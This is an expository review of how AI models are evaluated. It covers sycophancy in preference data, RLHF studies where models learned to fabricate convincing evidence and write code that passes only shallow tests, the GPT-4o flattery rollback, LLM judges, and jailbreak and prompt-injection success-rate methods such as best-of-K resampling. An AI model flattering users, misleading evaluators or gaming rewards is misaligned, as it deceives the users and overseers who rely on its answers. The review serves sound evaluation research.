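In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) distinguish justified from unjustified agreement with a user. They had a language model grade how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. Its grades matched human judgements on about 92% of test examples. They applied this grader to Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which collects preferences from five countries.

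| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RLHF data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Among unequal pairs, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable. In Anthropic's data, for example, raters leaned towards agreement by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim.

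When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, such as a mistaken view of who was at fault in a quarrel, Chatbot Arena voters favoured responses that agreed with them by 23.4 points. The preference for agreement was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where voters slightly preferred disagreement. Some of these subsets may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain. The contrast still suggests that a preference for flattery depends heavily on who votes and what they are asked to do.

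Ordinary preference tests may also understate how sycophantic a deployed assistant is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Putting a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Many assistants now remember their users, but a rater who compares two anonymous models in a new chat will not see the effect of that memory.

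### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

In the experiments on tone and agreement, researchers asked for the misleading answers or looked for them in existing data. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such answers by itself. They used RLHF to train small models on two tasks whose answers they could check. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, with a bonus for being right. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

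| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

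The models' actual correctness barely changed. Approval can rise in this way because it has two parts:

approval = ct + (1 − c)f

where c is the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve. In the Chatbot Arena setting, c was about 50%. A rise in f from 46.7% to 70.2% would therefore raise approval by about 12 points with no change in c or t, which is more than enough to account for the 9.4 points observed.

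After training, the models fabricated more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed the full set. The evaluators did make an effort, using all three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. But the average passage would take about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely partly on how convincing the argument sounded.

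Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this result applies to normal training. They inspected the original study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that the model could not answer about 87% of the questions. The reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward could depend only on how the argument sounded.

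When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. They repeated only the Chatbot Arena setting and did not rerun the human study. When they used the newer model but cut the passages as before, accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling, so the choice of model also mattered.

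The criticism greatly weakens the case that ordinary RLHF has this effect on reading questions. It is less damaging to the programming result, where the code cut off about a third of the problems. The human data still show that people's approval can rise without any improvement in correctness. The flaws that Chandna and colleagues found suggest that this risk is greatest on questions raters can't check in the time they have, since a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater who can't check the facts.

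### Over-optimising a reward model

In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring answer from many then favours both high quality and errors that raise the score. If the error has the same normal distribution for every answer, quality still improves, but more slowly than the score. Heavy training makes answers less like those the reward model learned from, and quality can fall only if the errors become larger or more systematic as this happens.

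In a recent study by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, one story-writing model was trained with a fine-tuned judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The reference judge's rating of this model peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by the end of the run, slightly below the rating of a model trained with an off-the-shelf version of the first model's judge.

Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its effect in training. A version that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs trained a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. People wrote the stories in the fixed set, but in training the judge compared stories written by a model that kept changing.

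A high reference rating can hide a loss of quality. In one of the better-rated runs, 94% of the writer's stories opened with the same line. Someone who compares two stories for the same prompt, one of them by another writer, cannot notice this repetition. An evaluator needs to read many answers from one model side by side or measure repetition directly.

Sharma and colleagues tested how often a preference model selects a sycophantic reply when a truthful one is available. They sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, an ideal selector that always preferred the truth still selected a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, presumably because no truthful reply was available. The preference model for Claude 2 selected one about 75% of the time, so it chose a truthful reply in only about a third of the cases where one existed.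 In other tests, stronger selection reduced some kinds of sycophancy, so optimising against a human-derived preference model doesn't always make a model more flattering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company had tested before the launch.

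Most of OpenAI's tests of the update gave good results. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, were generally positive, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in A/B tests, which compared it with the existing version using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. These tests suggested that people liked the new model. The safety tests required before launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

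The only warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others were concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive test results and launched the model. It later said that launching was the wrong decision.

The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then measured approval in a similar way, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model had learned to seek approval. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy flattery in one conversation but trust the assistant less after a week of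 it.

This is the company's own account, written within days, and it includes no win rates or sample sizes. Outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or how much each change contributed. But OpenAI had little reason to invent favourable test results for a model it had to withdraw. The episode is good evidence that real users can prefer a model whose behaviour its developer considers unsafe. A low attack success rate would not have helped either, because the users who received bad advice were not attacking the model.

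OpenAI has since committed to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to testing for sycophancy before release.

### Correcting for style, and whether to

The simplest remedy is to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models had written in the same style. AlpacaEval, an automated comparison on 805 instructions, has a version that does this for length. The correction subtracts the style term defined at the start of this section from the log-odds of winning. If model A wins 60% of comparisons (log-odds of 0.405), its answers are on average one unit longer, and γ = 0.25, then the corrected log-odds are 0.155. This lowers the win rate to 54% and the lead from 70 Elo points to 27.

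Such a correction can remove too much. People who ask how to repair a bicycle often want numbered steps, and an answer that covers three causes of a fault has to be longer than one that covers only one. The estimate of γ includes any real benefit that comes with the extra length, so the correction may penalise a model for being thorough. Correcting for agreement has the same problem, because a model should agree with a user who is right. OpenAI also noted that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, no single default personality could suit everyone.

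This objection is persuasive for features that users can judge as well as anyone, such as whether a layout is easy to follow. It fails for features that suggest something the reader hasn't checked, as a confident tone suggests accuracy. Citations can fall into either group, so it helps to count supporting and irrelevant ones separately. An evaluator who is unsure which case applies can publish both the raw and the corrected score. If a model's lead remains after the correction, that feature alone can't explain it. If the lead disappears, the evaluator should examine the answers more closely.

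One way to make preferences track quality more closely is to use better-qualified raters. SciArena's initial votes came from 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. On a sample of 400 questions, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, compared with the 63% to 77% typical of the RLHF studies. When asked again at least two weeks later, the first expert made the same choice 94% of the time. SciArena's lower coefficient for length fits the idea that experts are harder to impress, but SciArena also standardised the format of the answers and asked different questions, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

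Experts are expensive, and a cheaper step is to have ordinary raters check answers for a list of specific errors before they choose between them. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who did this gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. The check doesn't turn them into experts, and they give more attention to whichever faults are listed. If they miss an error during the check, their overall score won't reflect it either, and they often missed errors in confident answers.

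The most direct check is to include questions with known answers among the prompts, as Wen and colleagues did. The evaluator can then report how often raters approve correct answers and how often they approve wrong ones. If approval rises between two versions of a model mainly because raters accept more wrong answers, the gain is spurious. The check only works for subjects with checkable answers, and raters who judge well there may not judge well elsewhere. But it can expose unreliable raters before the developer trusts them on questions about personal dilemmas or politics.

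### Language models in place of raters

Human comparisons are slow and costly, so developers often have a language model choose between the answers instead. The best-known tests of this kind are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model and report a win rate (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026, *JudgeArena*).

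Language-model judges have some of the same biases as human raters, along with some of their own. They tend to favour the answer they read first, longer answers, and answers that they wrote or that resemble their own. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for the order bias, and a length correction reduces the bias towards longer answers. Self-preference is harder to remove because it depends on which model is the judge.

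The choice of judge can greatly change a model's win rate and rank. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, point out that Gemini 2.5's win rate on the Arena-Hard leaderboard fell from 79.0% with one judge to 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were about 2 points because they covered the choice of prompts but not the choice of judge.

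Kargi and Salinas also tested how well eight recent open models reproduce human votes. Each of the eight judged about 25,000 comparisons between 55 models from Chatbot Arena. The results are below.

| Question | Measure | Range across eight judges |
|---|---|---|
| Does the judge give the voter's verdict, with ties as a third option? | Raw agreement | 43.8–48.5% |
| Does it pick the same winner when neither calls a tie? | Raw agreement | 71.9–77.5% |
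| Does it put the models in the same order? | Rank correlation | 0.87–0.98 |
| Does it give them the same ratings? | Average error in Elo points | 27.5–63.4 |

A judge can rank models nearly correctly despite many disagreements, because its random errors average out over hundreds of comparisons per model. The 55 models also vary widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. Lushtaku and colleagues, who include Kargi and Salinas, looked only at the 20 models with the most votes in a newer collection. Those models were closer in strength, and the rank correlations were mostly around 0.7, with very wide confidence intervals. A judge that can tell a strong model from a weak one may be little help in choosing between two good candidates for release.

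Even with the right order, the distances can be wrong. The judges in Kargi and Salinas's study exaggerated the gaps, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low. A large part of the reason was that the usual method counts every win equally, whether the judge scored the answers 9 and 8 or 8 and 2. They therefore converted the difference in scores, s, into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

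with β chosen to match human votes. A narrow win then counts as only slightly better than a tie. This cut the average error to 17.9 Elo points, which is good enough to place a new model roughly but not to settle a 10-point lead.

Whether a low rate of agreement is the judge's fault depends on how predictable the votes are. Lushtaku and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match:

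κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On English prompts, their judges' kappa with the original voters was between 0.08 and 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 English and French prompts by hand, their own kappa with the voters was only 0.2. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the voters' varied tastes and careless choices, which no judge could predict.

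Experts are more consistent, which makes the judges' own limits clearer. The best judge on SciArena, OpenAI's o3, matched the expert's choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If two experts agree 82% of the time and make independent errors, each is right about 90% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a judge that matches them on 65.1% of pairs is right about 69% of the time. On specialist questions, this judge would therefore make roughly three times as many mistakes as an expert.

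### When AI feedback trains and evaluates the same model

If the language model that supplied the feedback for Constitutional AI, or a closely related model, also judges the result, a high score may show only that the trained model has learned the judge's preferences. Anthropic's two studies of the method avoided this problem by using crowdworkers for the final comparisons. Zhang's replication on Llama 3-8B may have it, because its unnamed judge could be GPT-4o, which also picked the training pairs.

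Raychev and colleagues' results are harder to interpret because their reference judge, training judges and writers all came from the same model family, Alibaba's Qwen3, and the reference judge had supplied the training judges' labels. In seven of eight settings, the reference judge rated writers higher when their training judges gave a verdict immediately than when those judges reasoned first. The reference judge also gave its verdicts immediately. When the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best outputs in two of these settings, it preferred the writers that the reference judge had favoured in only 42 of 80 comparisons. So few comparisons can't rule out a real advantage, but they give little support to the one in the reference judge's ratings.

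The instructions given to a judge can make evaluation circular in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 attractive-sounding values, including empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. They trained one small model on a judge's scores under instructions that stressed such values, and another under instructions that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is small, and values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. But a developer who evaluated the first model with the same instructions would probably have counted the extra agreement as an improvement in empathy.

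Using a judge from another company reduces the problem, though models trained on similar data may share the same tastes. A sample of human choices offers a stronger check, and it can also correct the judge's score:

corrected win rate = judge's rate on all prompts + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

Suppose an automated judge gives a model a win rate of 62% over 5,000 prompts. People also judged 400 of these prompts, and on those the model's win rate is 61% according to the judge and 54% according to the people. Subtracting this 7-point difference from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 55%. If the judge and the people pick the same winner three quarters of the time, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, the same as the 400 human choices alone would give. Giving the judge's scores half weight in the formula lowers the standard error to about 2.2 points. At the agreement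 rates that Kargi and Salinas found, thousands of automated comparisons therefore add little to a few hundred human ones.

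## Specifying the attack test: requests, attacker and number of attempts

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the model, and it means little until the evaluator has settled five things.

| Choice | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harmful goals | The list of requests, its origin, and the policy that an answer to each would break |
| Success criterion | What a reply must contain to count, for example usable instructions and not just the absence of a refusal |
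| Attacker | Knowledge of the system, access to it, and budget: attempts, turns per conversation and computing |
| System settings | Model version, hidden instructions, temperature, maximum reply length, and any filters around the model |
| Combining rule | How the results of several attempts become one result |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many published studies define the attack success rate ambiguously, and that the code released with them often omits the calculation.

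System settings can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. An ASR for Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 79%, depending on the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

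*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that even the maximum length of a reply could change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked for set phrases. Earlier studies had not used a standard length, so their figures were not comparable.

### The main request sets

Four public collections of harmful requests have been especially influential. Andy Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023 to test an automated attack. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to compare many attacks and defences under the same conditions. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) archived attack prompts and the models' replies alongside the requests in *JailbreakBench* so that others could repeat the results. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much a reply would help an attacker.

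| Set | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 requests and 500 harmful strings | Requests written by a language model on themes such as cybercrime, threats and misinformation |
| HarmBench | 510 requests | 200 standard, 100 on copyright, 100 with background text, 110 with an image |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Ten categories from OpenAI's usage policies, with a harmless request to match each harmful one |
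| StrongREJECT | 313 requests | Six categories that all the major providers prohibit, with at least 50 requests in each |

AdvBench's strings are used in a separate test, in which the attacker tries to make the model produce a given harmful text. According to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), the strings are 3 to 44 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Most studies use only AdvBench's 520 requests.

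Many of those requests repeat one another. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask how to make a bomb. A model that complies only with these has an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 0.2% for a model that complies only on a subject with one request. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) scored the similarity of AdvBench's requests on a scale where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% had a near-copy elsewhere in the set. At 0.85, only about 11% had no near-copy, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. There is no agreed threshold for a duplicate, and requests with the same stock opening will look alike even if their subjects differ, but the gap between AdvBench and the maths problems is too wide for that to matter much. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, at 16%.

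Because AdvBench contains duplicate requests, some researchers use a subset of 50 with the duplicates removed, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues did in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). However, 50 requests is a small sample for estimating an attack success rate.

HarmBench and StrongREJECT differ in how much an answer to their requests would help an attacker. HarmBench's contextual requests include specific background, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to convince of a false story about election fraud. A reply tailored to that background would be hard to get from a search engine. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) notes that such context also makes attacks substantially more successful, so results from the standard and contextual parts of HarmBench should be reported separately. StrongREJECT's requests all have answers that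 a person with internet access could write within an hour. Replies are therefore easy to score and safe to publish, but they give an attacker little that was hard to find, so a high ASR on StrongREJECT shows that the model's refusals can be broken but is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is.

JailbreakBench includes harmless requests to check for over-refusal. For example, one harmful request is for a business model for a fake charity, and the matching harmless request is for information about businesses that have misused donations. A defence that blocks both is probably reacting only to the subject.

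### Which sets remain in use

Researchers still use all four sets in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues used AdvBench, and *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) used both AdvBench and HarmBench. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models on StrongREJECT, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell included JailbreakBench among the benchmarks they compared. Golchin and Wetter counted more than 5,700 papers that have cited AdvBench, HarmBench or the main sets derived from them.

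Sending the AdvBench and HarmBench requests unchanged no longer reveals much about leading models. Golchin and Wetter tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and found an average attack success rate of 3.86% on AdvBench and 10.55% on HarmBench. The requests are now more useful as a starting point for building attacks than as a test on their own.

Developers now rely less on tests such as StrongREJECT. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* says that OpenAI published StrongREJECT results for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* instead used attacks from its own red-teaming, in conversations where the attacker can adapt and escalate. For plain harmful requests, it used difficult examples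 based on real conversations, because models had nearly reached the top score on OpenAI's older tests. In September, OpenAI described its safety results for GPT-6 Astra in similar terms, with requests from production and from human red-teamers.

Private requests are harder for developers to train on by accident, and those from real use are probably closer to what the model will face. But outsiders can't check whether private requests are harmful, distinct or difficult. Researchers found the faults in AdvBench through such checks.

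*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, with 24 requests in each of 11 categories of harm. It states that the attacker can only write a single message, and the test uses attacks of known types. The paper omits the exact attacks so that developers can't tune models to them and attackers can't copy them, but approved auditors can see the evidence.

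### Requests that break no policy

In a 2024 comparison of 17 attacks, Junjie Chu and colleagues used the 160 requests whose content validity Chouldechova and colleagues questioned. Chu's team also sent each request once without any attack. These baseline ASRs ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, they reached 0.8 to 0.94.

In these figures, nearly a third of the supposedly harmful requests count as successful attacks on one of the most cautious models in the study, even without any persuasion. This is probably because many of the requests broke no policy. Some only asked whether a model could do something forbidden. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various groups, Llama 3 took this to mean a marketing campaign and asked for details. Counting that reply as a successful attack doesn't measure whether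 the model would help with political manipulation.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. If a share u of the requests is harmless, the model answers all of those, and it complies with a share h of the harmful ones, then

baseline ASR = u + (1 − u)h

With u = 30% and h = 2%, the baseline is 31.4%. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured u for the whole set, but they show that a model can have a baseline of 31% and still almost never help with real harm.

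Chu and colleagues also compared categories, and reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on political activities, with an ASR over 0.80, although OpenAI's policy prohibits such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading, because hardly any of the requests in that category clearly broke the policy. Nobody had made the categories equally difficult either, so a higher ASR for one type of harm may only mean that its requests were milder. The comparison would make sense if each category's requests were a sample of what users really send, because the difference in ASR would then describe how the model behaves in use.

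One way to remove most harmless requests from a test set is to keep only those that current models refuse. Souly and colleagues did this for StrongREJECT, checking each request against the major providers' latest models. But this also removes any harmful request that models already answer, so the set can't be used to find harms that require no attack.

Another is to report the rate without an attack beside the rate with one. In the MLCommons test, eight openly available models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attacked ones. The attacks therefore added 7.57 percentage points, less than half of the higher rate. Their effect varied widely between models. The rate of unsafe replies rose by about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average change of around zero for the five larger ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies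 under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including errors by the judge and models refusing because they recognise the form of an attack, whatever it asks for.

### What the attacker can see and reuse

Some attacks put the request inside a fictional scene, translate it into a language with little training data, use persuasion, or put examples of compliance before it. Others use a program to search for text that makes the model less likely to refuse, or have a second language model rewrite the request after each failure. These methods need different kinds of access to the model. Someone who uses a public chatbot sees only its replies, while someone who has downloaded an open model can use its internal numbers to guide a search.

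Attacks also differ in how many queries they use. In 2024, Chao and colleagues' JailbreakBench leaderboard listed four attacks on a version of Llama-2-7B with a filter for unnatural text. One attack, with access to the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, used an average of 25 queries, while another, with full access to the model, used 12.8 million. JailbreakBench publishes these counts beside the success rates, so readers can decide which attacker concerns them.

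The term "attack success rate" covers several quantities, which differ in three independent ways.

| Kind of ASR | Meaning |
|---|---|
| One-shot | Each goal gets one attempt |
| Best-of-K | A goal counts if at least one of K attempts succeeds |
| Universal | The attacker uses the same attack for every goal |
| Goal-specific | The attacker may use a different attack for each goal |
| Direct | The attacker develops the attack on the model under test |
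| Transferred | The attacker develops it on another model, then tries it on this one |

A single figure might therefore be best-of-50, goal-specific and direct. The names for these settings also vary between papers. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1 of K" to mean best-of-K, but they found one paper that used "Top-1" for goal-specific results and another that used it for universal ones.

Suppose an attacker has two templates and ten goals. The first template works on goals 1 to 4 and the second on goals 4 to 7. Either template used alone as a universal attack has an ASR of 40%, but an attacker who can choose a template for each goal achieves 70%. The universal figure is the relevant one for a prompt that spreads online and that anyone can paste into a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal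 attacks. The goal-specific figure better indicates what a patient attacker with one aim can do.

The final test of a universal attack also needs requests that were not used to develop it. An attacker who tries 50 templates on 100 requests and reports the best template's success rate benefits from luck, just as a company does when it enters 27 variants in Chatbot Arena and publishes the highest score. HarmBench guards against this by setting aside 410 of its requests for testing and forbidding researchers to tune attacks or defences on them.

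Transferred attacks take little effort because an evaluator can reuse old prompts, but their failure is weak evidence that a defence works. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks developed on an undefended model give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against a defended one. An attacker who adapts to the defence may do much better.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

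1 − (1 − p)^K

For an attack that works only once in a hundred attempts, p = 0.01, and the formula gives these results:

| Attempts (K) | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The attack is no better in the last row than in the first. The attacker has just used it more often.

The last row is a real comparison from a 2023 paper on attacking open models, in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation. This method keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model generates text. They reported an ASR of 0.89 on Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for GCG, the automated attack published with AdvBench. Generation Exploitation used 49 settings with 8 replies at each, or 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether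 it was harmful. GCG refined its attack text over 500 steps but got only one reply per request at the end.

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures estimate different quantities, so they can't be used to tell which method works better. A request with only a 0.01 chance of success per attempt has a 0.98 chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. A fairer test, which nobody ran, would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the texts it produced along the way. GCG might still have done worse.

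To test whether the settings themselves made Llama 2 easier to attack, they collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 requests at each of the 49 settings. The one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 ASR rose as the settings made replies more random.

This can happen because a one-shot ASR is an average over requests and does not show how success is spread among them. Two models can both have a one-shot ASR of 20% but differ after 49 attempts. If a model always answers the same 20% of requests and never answers the rest, its ASR stays at 20%. If it answers every request 20% of the time, its ASR rises to almost 100%. Randomness moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern, as many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally, which made them likely to succeed at least once over enough attempts.

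### Asking again as a baseline

If repetition alone is this effective, an attack given K attempts has to succeed more often than the original request sent K times. Few studies make that comparison. Chu and colleagues allowed their 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request but tried the unaltered requests only once.

Chouldechova and colleagues supplied the missing baseline for Llama 2 7B Chat. They sent each of the 160 requests 50 times, unaltered, at a high temperature of 2.0, and obtained an ASR of 0.83. In the original study, the best attack had reached 0.88 ± 0.04, and most of the others had stayed below 0.6. The best attack therefore gained 57 percentage points over the one-shot baseline of 0.31 and 5 points over resampling.

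That 5-point gap is approximate. The two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this rules out a direct comparison, although they expected the judges to mostly agree. The set also includes the many requests that break no policy, which makes both figures look more alarming than they should. A temperature of 2.0 also makes the model's output far more random than it is in ordinary use.

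Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment without two of these problems. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. With one reply per request, the model refused every request, so the ASR was 0%. With 100 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests according to a language-model judge, and to roughly 42% when one of the researchers read the replies informally. With a cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases, the ASR was 100%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of judge as well as the number of attempts.

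Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models may be more consistent. The experiments still show that a higher success rate than a single unaltered request achieves is not evidence that an attack is clever. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing two baselines, one with a single attempt and one with the same settings and number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a tougher baseline that makes small random changes to the request on each attempt.

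### Any attempt, the average attempt or every attempt

Best-of-K is one of several ways to combine attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts at each of four goals, and the attempts succeed 5, 1, 1 and 0 times.

| Rule | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt succeeds | 3 of 4 goals | 75% |
| Average attempt | 7 of 20 attempts | 35% |
| Every attempt succeeds | 1 of 4 goals | 25% |

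Current work counts repeated attempts in three ways. Chu and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded. HarmBench uses an average, dividing the number of successful test cases by the total. OpenAI also uses an average for GPT-Red, its automated attacker, dividing successes by the number of queries. *The Great Pretender* (2026) argues that a test of how reliably an attack works should count a goal only if every attempt succeeds. Under this rule, more attempts lower the ASR. An attack that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts, although it almost always succeeds in at least one.

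Whether to count any success in K attempts (best-of-K) or average over the attempts depends on what the attacker does with the replies. Someone who wants an insulting message needs only one and can easily recognize it, so any success should count. Someone who asks for technical instructions may get one correct answer among dozens of wrong ones and be unable to tell which is correct. The average is more informative for that attacker, because a best-of-K score is realistic only if the attacker can judge the replies as well as the evaluator can.

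### Reporting the ASR as a curve

Different readers care about different numbers of attempts, so the most useful report gives the ASR at several. Anthropic published such rates for Claude Opus 4.5, based on a prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares the measured rates, as given in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, with the rates the formula would give if every attack scenario had the same 4.7% chance of success.

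| Attempts | Measured ASR | Predicted from a uniform 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula's prediction is fairly close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, because scenarios differ in difficulty. Once attacks have succeeded on the easy ones, further attempts are mostly on the hard ones. A one-shot ASR therefore can't be converted into a best-of-100 ASR with the formula alone.

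Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to

1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^a

Here n is the number of attempts made, N is the number for which we want to predict the ASR, and a depends on how many requests are close to impossible. When a is small, the ASR climbs slowly. With n = 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Applied to the figures for Opus 4.5, it gives an a of about 0.25 and an ASR of around 80% at 1,000 attempts. This is a rough estimate from three points, and it assumes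 that the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts.

A curve also shows when the ranking of two attacks depends on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random small changes to the request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the 15th. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna. An attack based on fictional scenes had a 32% success rate with one reply per goal, while one based on rewriting had 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five replies per goal, the fictional attack led by 66% to 16%. In this second comparison, the rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the reversal isn't due only to the number of replies.

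Evaluators who plot attack success against the number of attempts need to define an attempt, which may be one message or a long conversation. Two attacks with the same number of attempts can also take very different amounts of computing and time if one of them calls a second model or spends hours searching. If evaluators can't show all of this on one axis, they can at least report the computing and the extra model calls beside it.

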